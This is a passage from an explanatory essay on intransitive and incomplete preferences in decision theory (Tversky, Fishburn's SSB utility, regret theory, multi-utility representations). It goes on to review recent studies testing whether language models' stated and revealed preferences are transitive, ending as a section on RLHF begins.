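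Among 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with these gambles, but only six did when Tversky made the differences in probability larger. He also had 36 students choose between hypothetical college applicants, and 15 of them passed a similar screening. About 31 per cent of those 15 students' choices among three applicants were intransitive. The threshold rule predicted 30 per cent, and transitive preferences with some random variation predicted 20 per cent. None of these students had noticed that their choices were intransitive, and some asked to see the record.

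Tversky selected his participants, so his experiments do not show how common such cycles are, and he did not intend them to. Whether they show cycles at all is disputed. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reconsider his data and argue that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences is still lacking. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, trace the controversy to a statistical analysis that did not allow for participants having different true rankings. A person whose ranking is always transitive but changes from week to week can also seem to have a cycle when an experimenter combines her choices from different weeks. Birnbaum (2010) ran three new tests of the threshold rule itself and found few people whose choices fitted any lexicographic semiorder.

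Tversky also offered a more general model, which does not require people to ignore anything. An agent compares two options on each criterion, uses a function f to decide how much each difference counts, and adds up the results:

x ≻ y if and only if f₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + … + fₙ(uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)) > 0.

Majority rule is the extreme case in which f gives every advantage the value 1 and every disadvantage −1. A lexicographic semiorder is close to the case in which f gives small differences on the main criterion the value 0. Tversky proved that with three or more criteria, the model guarantees transitive preferences only if every f is linear, so that a difference twice as large counts twice as much. With two criteria, the two functions need only have the same shape.

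Alice, who kept turning up the current for $10,000, could therefore have cyclic preferences even if she took every small increase in pain into account, because one large increase may matter more to her than the small ones added together.

### Utility for pairs of options

Peter Fishburn took the comparison of two options as basic and dropped the criteria. His function φ assigns a number to each ordered pair of options, which is positive if the agent prefers the first and negative if the agent prefers the second:

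- p ≻ q if and only if φ(p, q) > 0.
- φ(p, q) = −φ(q, p).
- For lotteries, φ(p, q) = Σ p(x)q(y)φ(x, y), summed over every outcome x of p and every outcome y of q.

The second condition makes φ skew-symmetric and the third makes it bilinear, so the model is called skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility. To compare two lotteries, we average φ over all possible pairs of outcomes, with one outcome drawn independently from each lottery.

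Expected utility theory is the special case φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). The sum then becomes Σ p(x)u(x) − Σ q(y)u(y), so the agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Other choices of φ allow cycles, but this one rules them out because φ(A, B) + φ(B, C) + φ(C, A) = 0, and three positive numbers cannot add up to zero.

Fishburn gives an example about pay rises. An employee can have a 90 per cent chance of a 6 per cent rise, a 72 per cent chance of 8 per cent, or a 61 per cent chance of 10 per cent, with no rise otherwise. Suppose φ depends only on the difference between the two rises, and that differences of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points count as 1.2, 3, 6, 8 and 9.8. Comparing the first option with the second gives:

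| Result | Probability | φ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pay: 6 against 8 | 0.648 | −1.2 | −0.778 |
| Only the first pays: 6 against 0 | 0.252 | 6 | 1.512 |
| Only the second pays: 0 against 8 | 0.072 | −8 | −0.576 |

The total is about 0.158, so the employee prefers the first option to the second. The same calculation gives 0.046 for the second over the third and 0.139 for the third over the first, so her preferences form a cycle. Yet her preferences over guaranteed pay rises are transitive, since she always prefers more money.

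Preferring whichever lottery is more likely to pay more can also produce cycles. Suppose lottery A gives equal chances of $2, $4 or $9, lottery B of $1, $6 or $8, and lottery C of $3, $5 or $7. A pays more than B in five of the nine equally likely combinations, and the same is true of B against C and of C against A. Blavatskyy (2006), in *Axiomatization of a Preference for Most Probable Winner*, shows that an SSB function can represent such preferences, with φ taking only the values 1, 0 and −1 between outcomes. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries on this principle and found that cycles can be the most common pattern of preference over them.

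### Regret

The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed regret theory in 1982. On this theory, people enjoy an outcome less if they would have had something better by choosing differently, and more if they would have had something worse. So φ(x, y) measures the advantage of getting x and missing y, including the regret or relief. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2014) explain that for this kind of model to account for the common departures from expected utility, large differences must count disproportionately. For amounts x ≥ y ≥ z:

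φ(x, z) ≥ φ(x, y) + φ(y, z).

Under expected utility, the two sides are equal, but if the left side is larger, cycles can occur. In an example from Fishburn, the prizes from four acts depend on which of four equally likely states occurs.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| g | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| h | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
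| k | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 |

Act f pays $1,000 more than g in three states and $3,000 less in the fourth. If one large regret outweighs three small ones, the agent prefers g to f. For the same reason, the agent prefers h to g, k to h, and f to k, which completes a cycle. Someone who minds large regrets less may have the opposite cycle.

All four acts give the same chances of the same prizes, so expected utility theory counts them as equally good. SSB utility would too if the prizes came from separate draws, because φ(p, p) = 0. Brandl and Brandt (2017) note in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* that SSB utility and regret theory coincide when the two options' outcomes are independent. To represent the cycle, we have to compare the acts state by state, as Fishburn and LaValle (1987) do in *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under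 Uncertainty*. A critic will say that nobody should care which state a prize comes in. A defender of regret theory can answer, as Maurice did about cowardice, that the outcome of a choice includes what you turned down.

### What pairwise utility rules out

SSB utility allows cyclic preferences, but within limits. It allows preference reversals such as those in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment. These form a cycle because people prefer the safe bet to the risky bet, treat each bet as equal to its price, and prefer the risky bet's price to the safe bet's lower price. But if φ never falls when its first outcome improves, someone who prefers the safe bet cannot price the risky one above the safe bet's top prize, because that price in cash would be better than anything the safe bet could pay. The safe bet in that experiment paid at most $4, so a person who preferred it but priced the risky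 bet at $5 would violate the theory.

Fishburn also describes answers that seem reasonable but do not fit. Suppose someone is indifferent between the two options in each row:

| First option | Second option |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $1,000 |
| 50% chance of winning $2,000, otherwise nothing | 80% chance of winning $2,000, otherwise losing $1,000 |
| 50% chance of losing $1,000, otherwise nothing | 70% chance of losing $1,000, otherwise winning $2,000 |

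In the SSB model, the first row implies that winning $2,000 rather than nothing counts for exactly as much as getting nothing rather than losing $1,000. If we set this amount to 1, the second row implies that winning $2,000 rather than losing $1,000 counts for 3, but the third row implies that it counts for 4/3. So no SSB function represents all three answers.

### A lottery that she never disprefers

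The fruit-eater has no best option among the three fruits, but she can have one if she can also choose lotteries over them. Germain Kreweras showed in 1961 that if her preferences fit the SSB model, the fruits and lotteries always include some lottery to which she prefers none of the others. This is an objection to philosophers and economists who defend transitivity by arguing that someone with a cycle has no best option.

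The proof applies John von Neumann's minimax theorem to a game in which Row picks a lottery p, Column picks a lottery q, and Column pays Row φ(p, q), or collects from Row if φ(p, q) is negative. The theorem gives a value v such that some lottery guarantees Row at least v, and some lottery ensures that Column pays no more than v. Because φ(p, q) = −φ(q, p), the players are in the same position and each can copy the other's lottery. If v were positive, Column could use Row's lottery to guarantee a gain too, but they cannot both gain. If v were negative, Row could use Column's lottery to do better than v. So v is zero, and some lottery p* has φ(p*, q) ≥ 0 for every q.

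We can find it for the fruit-eater by supposing that her three preferences are equally strong, with φ = 1 for each. Let s, a and c be the chances of strawberries, apples and cherries. Then:

- φ(p, strawberries) = c − a
- φ(p, apples) = s − c
- φ(p, cherries) = a − s

None of these may be negative, so c ≥ a, s ≥ c and a ≥ s. These inequalities hold together only if all three chances are equal, so the lottery gives one third to each fruit. She is indifferent between this lottery and any of the three fruits.

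If the strengths differ, each fruit's chance is proportional to the strength of her preference between the other two. Brandl and Brandt apply this to 100 delegates choosing among budget proposals. Proposal A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. With these margins as φ, the best mixture is one sixth A, one sixth B and two thirds C. A government can divide its budget in these proportions instead of drawing lots. We could also treat criteria as voters, which would give the person who counts criteria an answer where majority rule alone gives none.

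Brandl and Brandt argue that an agent who can choose such a mixture escapes the money pump, because she would not prefer any available option to it. This holds for a budget that stays mixed, but a fruit lottery eventually leaves her with one fruit. If she draws strawberries, she will again prefer cherries, and a trader who waits until after the draw can charge her to swap.

### Gaps as disagreement among utility functions

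SSB utility treats φ = 0 as indifference, so it cannot represent a gap in preferences. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 how to keep a utility function without completeness. Whenever the agent prefers p to q, p has the higher expected utility, but p may also have the higher expected utility when she does not prefer it. The function therefore does not show where the gaps are.

Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004 by using a set U of utility functions:

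p ≽ q if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U.

The agent prefers p to q if every function ranks p at least as high as q and at least one ranks it higher. She is indifferent if every function ranks them equally, and she has a gap if some functions rank p higher and others rank q higher. The representation drops completeness from the axioms of expected utility theory but keeps transitivity, independence and continuity.

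Suppose a woman has two utility functions in her set, u(x) = x and u(x) = √x, and someone offers her an even chance of $0 or $1,000. By the first function, the gamble is worth $500. By the second, its expected utility is ½√1,000, or about 15.8, which is the utility of $250. So she prefers $500 or more to the gamble, and the gamble to $250 or less. The two functions disagree about every sum in between, so her preferences have a gap there. Adding the two functions gives one of Aumann's one-way functions, x + √x, which values the gamble at about $494, although she has no view on how $494 compares with the gamble.

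A forced choice cannot reveal a gap in someone's preferences. *Reasons, Rationality and Preferences* (Yasgur 2011) discusses Michael Mandler's criticism of the claim that people's preferences must be complete because we can always make them choose by threatening them with something worse. The choice shows which option they take under pressure, but it doesn't show which they think is better. May's and Tversky's experiments required subjects to choose, so they could not have detected gaps.

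A better test, which also revealed Nora's gap between law and music, is to change one option slightly. Fishburn considers someone who has no preference between this gamble and $366, or between it and $367, but prefers $367 to $366. Since the extra dollar does not make her prefer the cash, she has a gap, unless she has the kind of threshold that Luce described. We can rule out a threshold by adding another dollar. If she notices each dollar, then $368 and $366 are more than two thresholds apart, and the gamble cannot be within one threshold of both. On Luce's model she would have to prefer $368 to the gamble or the gamble to $366, but the woman with two utility functions has neither preference.

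The model cannot represent cycles. If every function ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then every function ranks A at least as high as C. It keeps the independence axiom, so it does not fit people who make Allais's choices. It also makes the edges of a gap unrealistically sharp, since someone who cannot put a price on the gamble is unlikely to know that her doubts begin just above $250.

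### What a cyclic or undecided agent should choose

If the fruit-eater has to pick one of the three fruits, majority rule gives no answer, because each fruit loses to another. She could compare two fruits and then compare the winner with the third, but the result would depend on the order, since the fruit she leaves until last always wins.

The employer's threshold rule extends more easily to three options. He can first discard any applicant whose intelligence score is more than one point below the best, which eliminates Xavier. He then chooses the more experienced of the other two, Yusuf. But if Zoe withdraws, he will choose Xavier over Yusuf, so his choice between these two depends on an applicant he was not going to hire.

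SSB utility avoids this. If an agent can choose any mixture of her options and prefers nothing to a particular mixture, she will still prefer nothing to it when options it does not use are removed. For instance, the delegates' best budget does not change when someone withdraws a fourth proposal that it did not use. Brandl and Brandt prove that such consistent choice requires preferences to be continuous and convex, but does not require them to be transitive. Convexity means, among other things, that someone who prefers p to both q and r also prefers p to any lottery between q and r. This is a good answer to the claim that only transitive preferences can guide choice, but it helps the fruit-eater only if she can choose a mixture. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden extend their theory to choices among more than two actions and show that an agent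 who feels regret will not trade in an endless cycle or let a money pump bankrupt her.

An agent with gaps may choose any option to which she prefers nothing else. Suppose Nora, who could not decide between law and music, also has a place to study history, and that her two utility functions give these values:

| | Law | Music | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Second function | 5 | 10 | 7 |

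She has a preferential gap between every two subjects, so she may choose any of them. But a coin toss between law and music has an expected utility of 7.5 on both utility functions, so she prefers the toss to history. If she is willing to toss a coin, she should not choose history, even though she will not prefer the subject the coin selects over history.

Nora could also adopt one of her functions and maximise it, which would make her choose like an agent with complete preferences. Her preferences don't determine which function to adopt. If she adopts neither, she still needs something like Thornley's policy to avoid trading her law place for the same place with $100 less.

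## Tests of consistency in people and language models

It is hard to tell whether a person or language model has cyclic preferences, because their choices vary. Someone who takes strawberries over apples today may take apples tomorrow, and a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Either may therefore make cyclic choices without having cyclic preferences.

### Telling a cycle from noise

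Suppose a person chooses once between each pair of three fruits by tossing a coin. Two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles, so a quarter of such people will seem to have cyclic preferences. Even someone with a firm ranking who randomly chooses against it in 10 per cent of choices will produce a cycle 9 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore ask about each pair many times and study how often each option is chosen.

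The proportions need interpreting too, because someone with transitive preferences could give varying answers for different reasons. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, use three tests:

- Half test: there is one ranking of the options such that, in every pair, the chooser picks the higher-ranked option at least half the time.
- 90 per cent test: there is one ranking such that, in every pair, the chooser picks the higher-ranked option at least 90 per cent of the time.
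- Mixture test: the chooser has one or more rankings, each of them transitive, and uses one or another from choice to choice. The probability of choosing A over B is the total share of the rankings that put A above B.

The half test and the 90 per cent test treat departures from the ranking as errors, while the mixture test treats them as changes of mind. Anyone who passes the 90 per cent test also passes the half test, but someone can pass the half test and fail the mixture test, or the reverse. Imagine that the fruit-eater's ranking depends on her mood:

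| Her ranking, best first | Share of the time |
|---|---|
| Strawberries, apples, cherries | 40% |
| Apples, cherries, strawberries | 20% |
| Cherries, strawberries, apples | 20% |
| Cherries, apples, strawberries | 20% |

She takes strawberries over apples, apples over cherries, and cherries over strawberries, each 60 per cent of the time. She fails the half test, although she never has a cyclic preference. If she instead always takes strawberries over apples and apples over cherries, but tosses a coin between strawberries and cherries, she passes the half test and fails the mixture test. She fails because all her rankings would have to put strawberries above apples and apples above cherries, and therefore strawberries above cherries.

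The mixture test implies an inequality for any three options. If A is above B in 80 per cent of someone's rankings, and B is above C in 70 per cent, then both must be true in at least 50 per cent, and in those rankings A is above C. In general, where P(A, B) is the probability of choosing A over B:

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1.

With up to five options, proportions that satisfy every inequality of this kind pass the test. With more options there are further conditions.

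### What the tests find in people

The fruit-eater's moods show why Tversky's majority standard for his students' preferences was risky. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober doubted that his data showed cycles, and argued that failing the half test does not establish that anyone's preferences are intransitive. They also re-examined data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that in many of the experiments designed to produce intransitive choices, the choices fit a mixture of transitive rankings. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* cites their work as evidence that violations of transitivity are relatively scarce.

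Researchers have also disagreed about which individuals have intransitive preferences. In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Kalenscher and colleagues looked for brain activity associated with such preferences and sorted their participants with a numerical index of intransitivity. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) objected in a commentary that the index was not based on any model of how people choose. Without such a model, a high score could reflect unstable preferences rather than cyclic ones. They reclassified the participants using the half and mixture tests. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* also applied the mixture test, to people who had chosen up to 15 times between each pair of five items, and found that those with the damage had unstable preferences but not intransitive ones.

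Regenwetter and other colleagues extended the method to moral judgment in 2025. Wasson and colleagues report that people were also transitive in judging which of two wrongs was worse, and that most ranked physical harm as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad.

These results are good evidence against the idea that cyclic preferences are common, but the mixture test is lenient when there are few options. With three options, two thirds of all possible combinations of proportions pass it. The test is much harder to pass with five or more. Samples of 15 or 20 choices per pair are also too small for any statistical test to detect small violations.

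### A utility function fitted to a language model

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have coherent preferences. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, which of two they would prefer, "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

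They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and the model's probability of choosing x over y is

P(x, y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The further apart two averages are, compared with the noise, the more reliably the model should choose the better outcome.

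The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Larger models were also more decisive, and in the largest, the probability that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle was below 1 per cent. A chooser who followed a fixed ranking 99 per cent of the time on every pair would produce cycles at about that rate. Decisiveness alone could not explain the low rate, since a model that made firm but arbitrary choices would produce cycles in a quarter of cases. The rankings of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages or changed the wording.

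This is strong evidence that the models' answers have an overall order, but weaker evidence that the order holds for close comparisons. Three outcomes drawn at random from such a varied list will often differ greatly in value, and a model can rank a kayak above an asteroid strike without a refined set of values.

### Improving one option step by step

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) made closer comparisons. They reason that if a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. If it prefers A to B and the improved A to A, but B to the improved A, its preferences form a cycle.

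They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Anthropic's Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. After people reviewed the ladders, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to check that each step was a real improvement, and kept 100 of the 146. They then had each model choose between every step and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair, and averaged over both orders of presentation. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder's outcome over one statement as the outcome improved. If a model is coherent, its curves should never fall.

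The researchers tested ten models, some of them both with and without reasoning, which here means writing out intermediate steps before answering. On average, 59.5 per cent of the curves never fell. Six models allow a direct comparison:

| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
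| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning made all three versions of GPT-5.4 much more consistent, but it made GLM-4.5 less consistent. Larger models were not reliably more consistent than smaller ones. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 60.0 per cent without reasoning, also did better than the full GPT-5.4.

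When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. They were inconsistent only when they compared the steps with something else.

A falling curve does not always indicate a cycle, however. If a model chooses an outcome over a statement in 19 trials out of 20, and the improved outcome in 18, its curve falls, but it still prefers the outcome to the statement in both cases. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is strict, and other measures showed less inconsistency. On average, the closest curve that never falls accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in the choices. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to 80 per cent of the comparisons and used it to predict the rest. Given one trial in which the language model chose the ladder's outcome and one in which it did not, the statistical model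 ranked the two correctly 91.8 per cent of the time, compared with 66.4 per cent when the researchers shuffled the steps.

The measure can also overstate consistency, because a flat curve never falls. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but its average curve was notably flat, and only 58 per cent of its curves showed a statistically reliable rise, the lowest share of any model. Some of its consistency may come from improvements that were too small to change its choices. Ajayi and colleagues also found large differences between topics, with religion among the least consistent, and suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training data. That explanation is plausible, but only one of the 100 ladders was about religion.

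### Ranking moral wrongs

Wasson and colleagues applied their three tests to moral choices. They used short descriptions of seven kinds of wrong (physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness, disloyalty, disrespect for authority, restriction of liberty and violation of sanctity). One set of descriptions includes a boy throwing rocks at cows, for physical harm, and a former US general saying publicly that he would never buy an American product, for disloyalty. Each model saw two descriptions at a time and had to answer "1" or "2" to indicate which was worse. The seven wrongs make 21 pairs. Each model judged every pair at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 for the five models.

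Before a language model produces a word, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers could read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly instead of asking each question repeatedly. This method does not work once a model has written out its reasoning, so the models answered without reasoning. The study leaves out Anthropic's Claude models because these probabilities are not available for them.

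| Model | Half test (of 12) | 90 per cent test | Mixture test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total (of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

The 36 passes are far more than chance would produce. Only 0.24 per cent of the possible patterns of choice among seven options are transitive, so random choices would rarely pass even once in 60 sets. Most of the failures were also narrow. In 15 of the 24 sets that failed the half test, only one of the 35 possible groups of three options formed a cycle.

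The order of presentation is a more serious problem. Swapping the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented a ranking, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from the worst wrong to the second least bad, and the rest of the ranking was almost reversed. This suggests that position affected the model's choices more than content did. If researchers always listed the wrongs in the same sequence, a model that always chose the first of the two would pass all three tests and appear to have a moral ranking.

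People's moral judgments also shift with the order of presentation. The comparison between people and models is not quite fair, however. Wasson and colleagues had exact probabilities for the models' choices, so even a slight departure from a mixture of rankings counted as a failure. A person with the same departure would usually pass, because a few choices per pair would be too few to reveal it.

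### Order that appears only after averaging

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices across its 12 sets, every model except Llama passed both the half test and the mixture test. This included Gemini, which had failed the mixture test in every individual set. The four averaged rankings were also very similar, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, as in most people's rankings.

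Averaging can produce order in this way because opposite cycles cancel out:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of choices | 90% | 90% | 40% | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |
| Another set | 40% | 40% | 90% | B beats A, C beats B, A beats C |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% | A, then B, then C |

Both sets fail the half test and the mixture test, but their average passes both. Averaging can also make a chooser fail the half test, as it does for the fruit-eater's moods, but it can never make a chooser fail the mixture test, because an average of mixtures is a mixture.

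For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the model's averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from its individual sets. Wasson and colleagues say the same of GPT-5.2, but the ranking they list for both versions of its fourth set matches its averaged one. They conclude that the shared moral ranking is an artefact.

This may go slightly too far. If a model always picks the first option, averaging over both orders gives each option 50 per cent, and it seems reasonable to call the model indifferent. Averaging can also reveal a weak preference hidden by a strong habit of picking the first option. The common ranking may also reflect the descriptions, since people had rated the physical harms as worse than the disloyalty at every level of severity. But someone who asks a model for advice gets one answer to one version of a question, and an averaged ranking may predict that answer poorly.

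### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Orders of presentation | Reasoning | Evidence of consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 23, including GPT-4o | Averaged | Immediate answers | Few cycles; one utility function fits |
| Ajayi and colleagues | 10, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 | Averaged | Off and on | Curves that never fall |
| Wasson and colleagues | GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick | Separate | Off | Three tests on each set |

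Part of the disagreement is about how much order counts as coherence. A utility function can fit most of a model's choices even when many small groups of choices include some that contradict its ranking. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Kimi K2.5, and the fitted rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing. Even at that high rate, if mismatches occurred at random, all 21 pairwise choices among seven options would match the ranking only about 30 per cent of the time.

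Ajayi and colleagues stress that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes is easier than predicting choices about new ones. Mazeika and colleagues tested their fitted utilities, but on further comparisons between the same 500 outcomes. The ladders are a better test of whether a model's choices reflect values that apply more widely, because each step changes the amount of something the model is supposed to care about.

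The difficulty of the choices probably matters as much. Wasson and colleagues grouped wrongs of roughly similar severity, so many of their comparisons were close. They also treated the two orders of presentation separately and did not let the models reason before answering. The results for GPT-5.4 suggest that reasoning might have raised the scores, but those for GLM-4.5 show that it does not always help. Nobody has yet run the three tests on models that reason first.

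### One ranking, several, or none

If noise does not fully explain a model's cycles, the model may be switching between rankings, as the fruit-eater does. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this on seven open-weight models, the newest being Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B. The models compared 50 items in each of four areas: the populations of US cities, the half-lives of isotopes, jokes, and people whom a runaway car might kill.

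If a model gives each item a fixed score, and the same kind of random noise affects every score, its choices must meet a stricter condition than the half test. When it chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time each, it must choose A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. Chawla and colleagues found too many violations for noise to explain, even among questions with the same wording and order. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

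A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' other choices better than a single ranking did. Predicting DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices in the car dilemmas took the equivalent of almost five rankings, while Gemma 4 31B's took one. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models absorb the conflicting values of the many people who wrote their training data. Conflicting values can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo 3 7B also needed almost five rankings for city populations, where the correct answer doesn't depend on values. Gaps in a model's knowledge may sometimes be the reason it needs several rankings.

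These findings and those of Wasson and colleagues, whose models mostly failed the mixture test, can both be right. Chawla and colleagues asked which of two descriptions predicts better, while Wasson and colleagues asked whether a mixture describes the choices exactly. Several rankings can approximate the choices better than one ranking does, even if they don't describe them exactly.

### Choices that models act on

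All the tests so far concern what models say they would choose, and these stated preferences may not guide what they do. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* found that models' stated preferences were highly consistent but did not work as incentives in behavioural tests.

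Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. Some choices were between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting words alphabetically. Others were between questions to answer or between pieces of professional work. To save money, the researchers cut off the professional work after 300 tokens (a few hundred words), without telling the models in advance. Cycles became rarer as the models' general capability rose, which confirms that Mazeika and colleagues' finding holds when choices have some consequence.

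The consequence may not matter much, since it is unclear whether a tedious task is bad for a model in any way. Several models also strongly tended to choose the option in one position. Wang and colleagues removed this bias from their estimates of how much the models liked each task, but it could still have created or hidden some of the cycles they counted. They also mention a study by Yamin and colleagues (2026) that found only moderate coherence in the preferences models reveal through their choices.

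Other researchers have inferred preferences from choices between actions with uncertain results. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that these inferred preferences described models' later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did. So a model may act on fairly stable preferences that differ from those it states, and a test of its stated preferences could then find inconsistency, or consistency, that is absent from the preferences it acts on.

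Software agents increasingly use language models to work out what a person wants, for example by estimating how much the person would pay for an item. If the person would pay $10 for one mug and $6 for another, they should be willing to pay $4 to exchange the second for the first. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' estimates agree in this way and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the estimates. An agent that relies on such a function may therefore choose differently depending on which questions it put to the model.

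None of these results covers the leading models released since the middle of 2026.

### Goldstein's argument that next-word predictors must cycle

Simon Goldstein, who is also one of the authors of *AI Revealed Preferences*, had argued earlier that no improvement in language models could make them fully consistent. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, reasons as follows:

1. An ideally rational language model would assign probabilities to answers according to their meaning. Its probabilities for "strawberries" and "apples", when someone asks which it prefers, would therefore depend on how likely it considers each ranking of the fruits.
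2. Because it learns to predict what people write, and people disagree, it will spread its probability over several rankings.
3. It gives the most probable answer to each question, or picks an answer at random according to the probabilities.
4. If it gives the most probable answers, they can form a cycle. If it picks at random, its answers will sometimes form one.

Goldstein's example has the same proportions as the fruit-eater's moods. A model with those probabilities would choose strawberries over apples, apples over cherries, and cherries over strawberries, each with 60 per cent probability. If it always gave the most probable answer, it would make these choices every time, and a trader could exploit it.

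He argues that a model's estimates of probability will conflict for the same reason. Suppose that A and B cannot both be true, and that a model considers three hypotheses:

| Weight | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The model's most probable answers are 30 per cent for A, 40 per cent for B, and 30 per cent for "A or B", although the last figure should be the sum of the other two. If it trades bets that pay $100 at these prices, it will buy a bet on A for $30 and a bet on B for $40, sell a bet on "A or B" for $30, and lose $40 whatever happens. A person with the same doubts could average the hypotheses and give consistent answers of 21 per cent for A, 25 per cent for B, and 46 per cent for "A or B".

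Wasson and colleagues' data allow a test of Goldstein's argument about preferences. If a model's probabilities came from a distribution over rankings, as his first step requires, its choices would pass the mixture test, and any set with the cycles he describes would pass the mixture test but fail the half test. None of the 60 sets did this. All 13 sets that passed the mixture test also passed the half test. The 24 sets that contained cycles failed both, so the models do have cyclic preferences, but not for the reason Goldstein gives.

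The other 23 sets passed the half test and failed the mixture test. The models' most probable answers in these sets were consistent, but their probabilities did not fit any probability distribution over rankings. Goldstein considers this possibility but doubts that models will behave this way, because he expects it to make them worse at predicting text. Some of these sets may have failed the mixture test only narrowly, but they show that models can answer consistently without the kind of probabilities he describes.

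Nor does uncertainty about rankings guarantee a cycle. For any three options, the inequality behind the mixture test implies that

P(A, B) + P(B, C) + P(C, A) ≤ 2,

so the three probabilities cannot all be above two thirds. A model that fits Goldstein's description and decides every pair by more than two to one will therefore have no cycles in its most probable answers. He expects training to keep models from becoming so decisive, since it penalises extreme predictions. But GPT-5.2 passed the 90 per cent test in half of its sets, and Ajayi and colleagues found that models' choices were usually close to unanimous. Goldstein's argument shows that a next-word predictor can have cycles even if its probabilities are perfectly coherent, but not that it must.

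He also allows for an exception within a single conversation, where a model has access to its earlier answers and can choose in a way that fits them, as a resolute chooser keeps to a plan. Mazeika, Ajayi, Wasson and their colleagues asked each question separately, so their results describe the model's consistency across many conversations. An agent with access to its previous decisions during a long task could be more consistent than any of these tests suggest.

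## Training a system on people's inconsistent choices

Developers train language models partly on people's choices. Someone sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and many thousands of these picks become training data. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the picks to fit a reward model, which scores answers, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. The picks often conflict, because people disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves. Whether training preserves these conflicts depends on how developers turn picks into scores.

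### One score per answer

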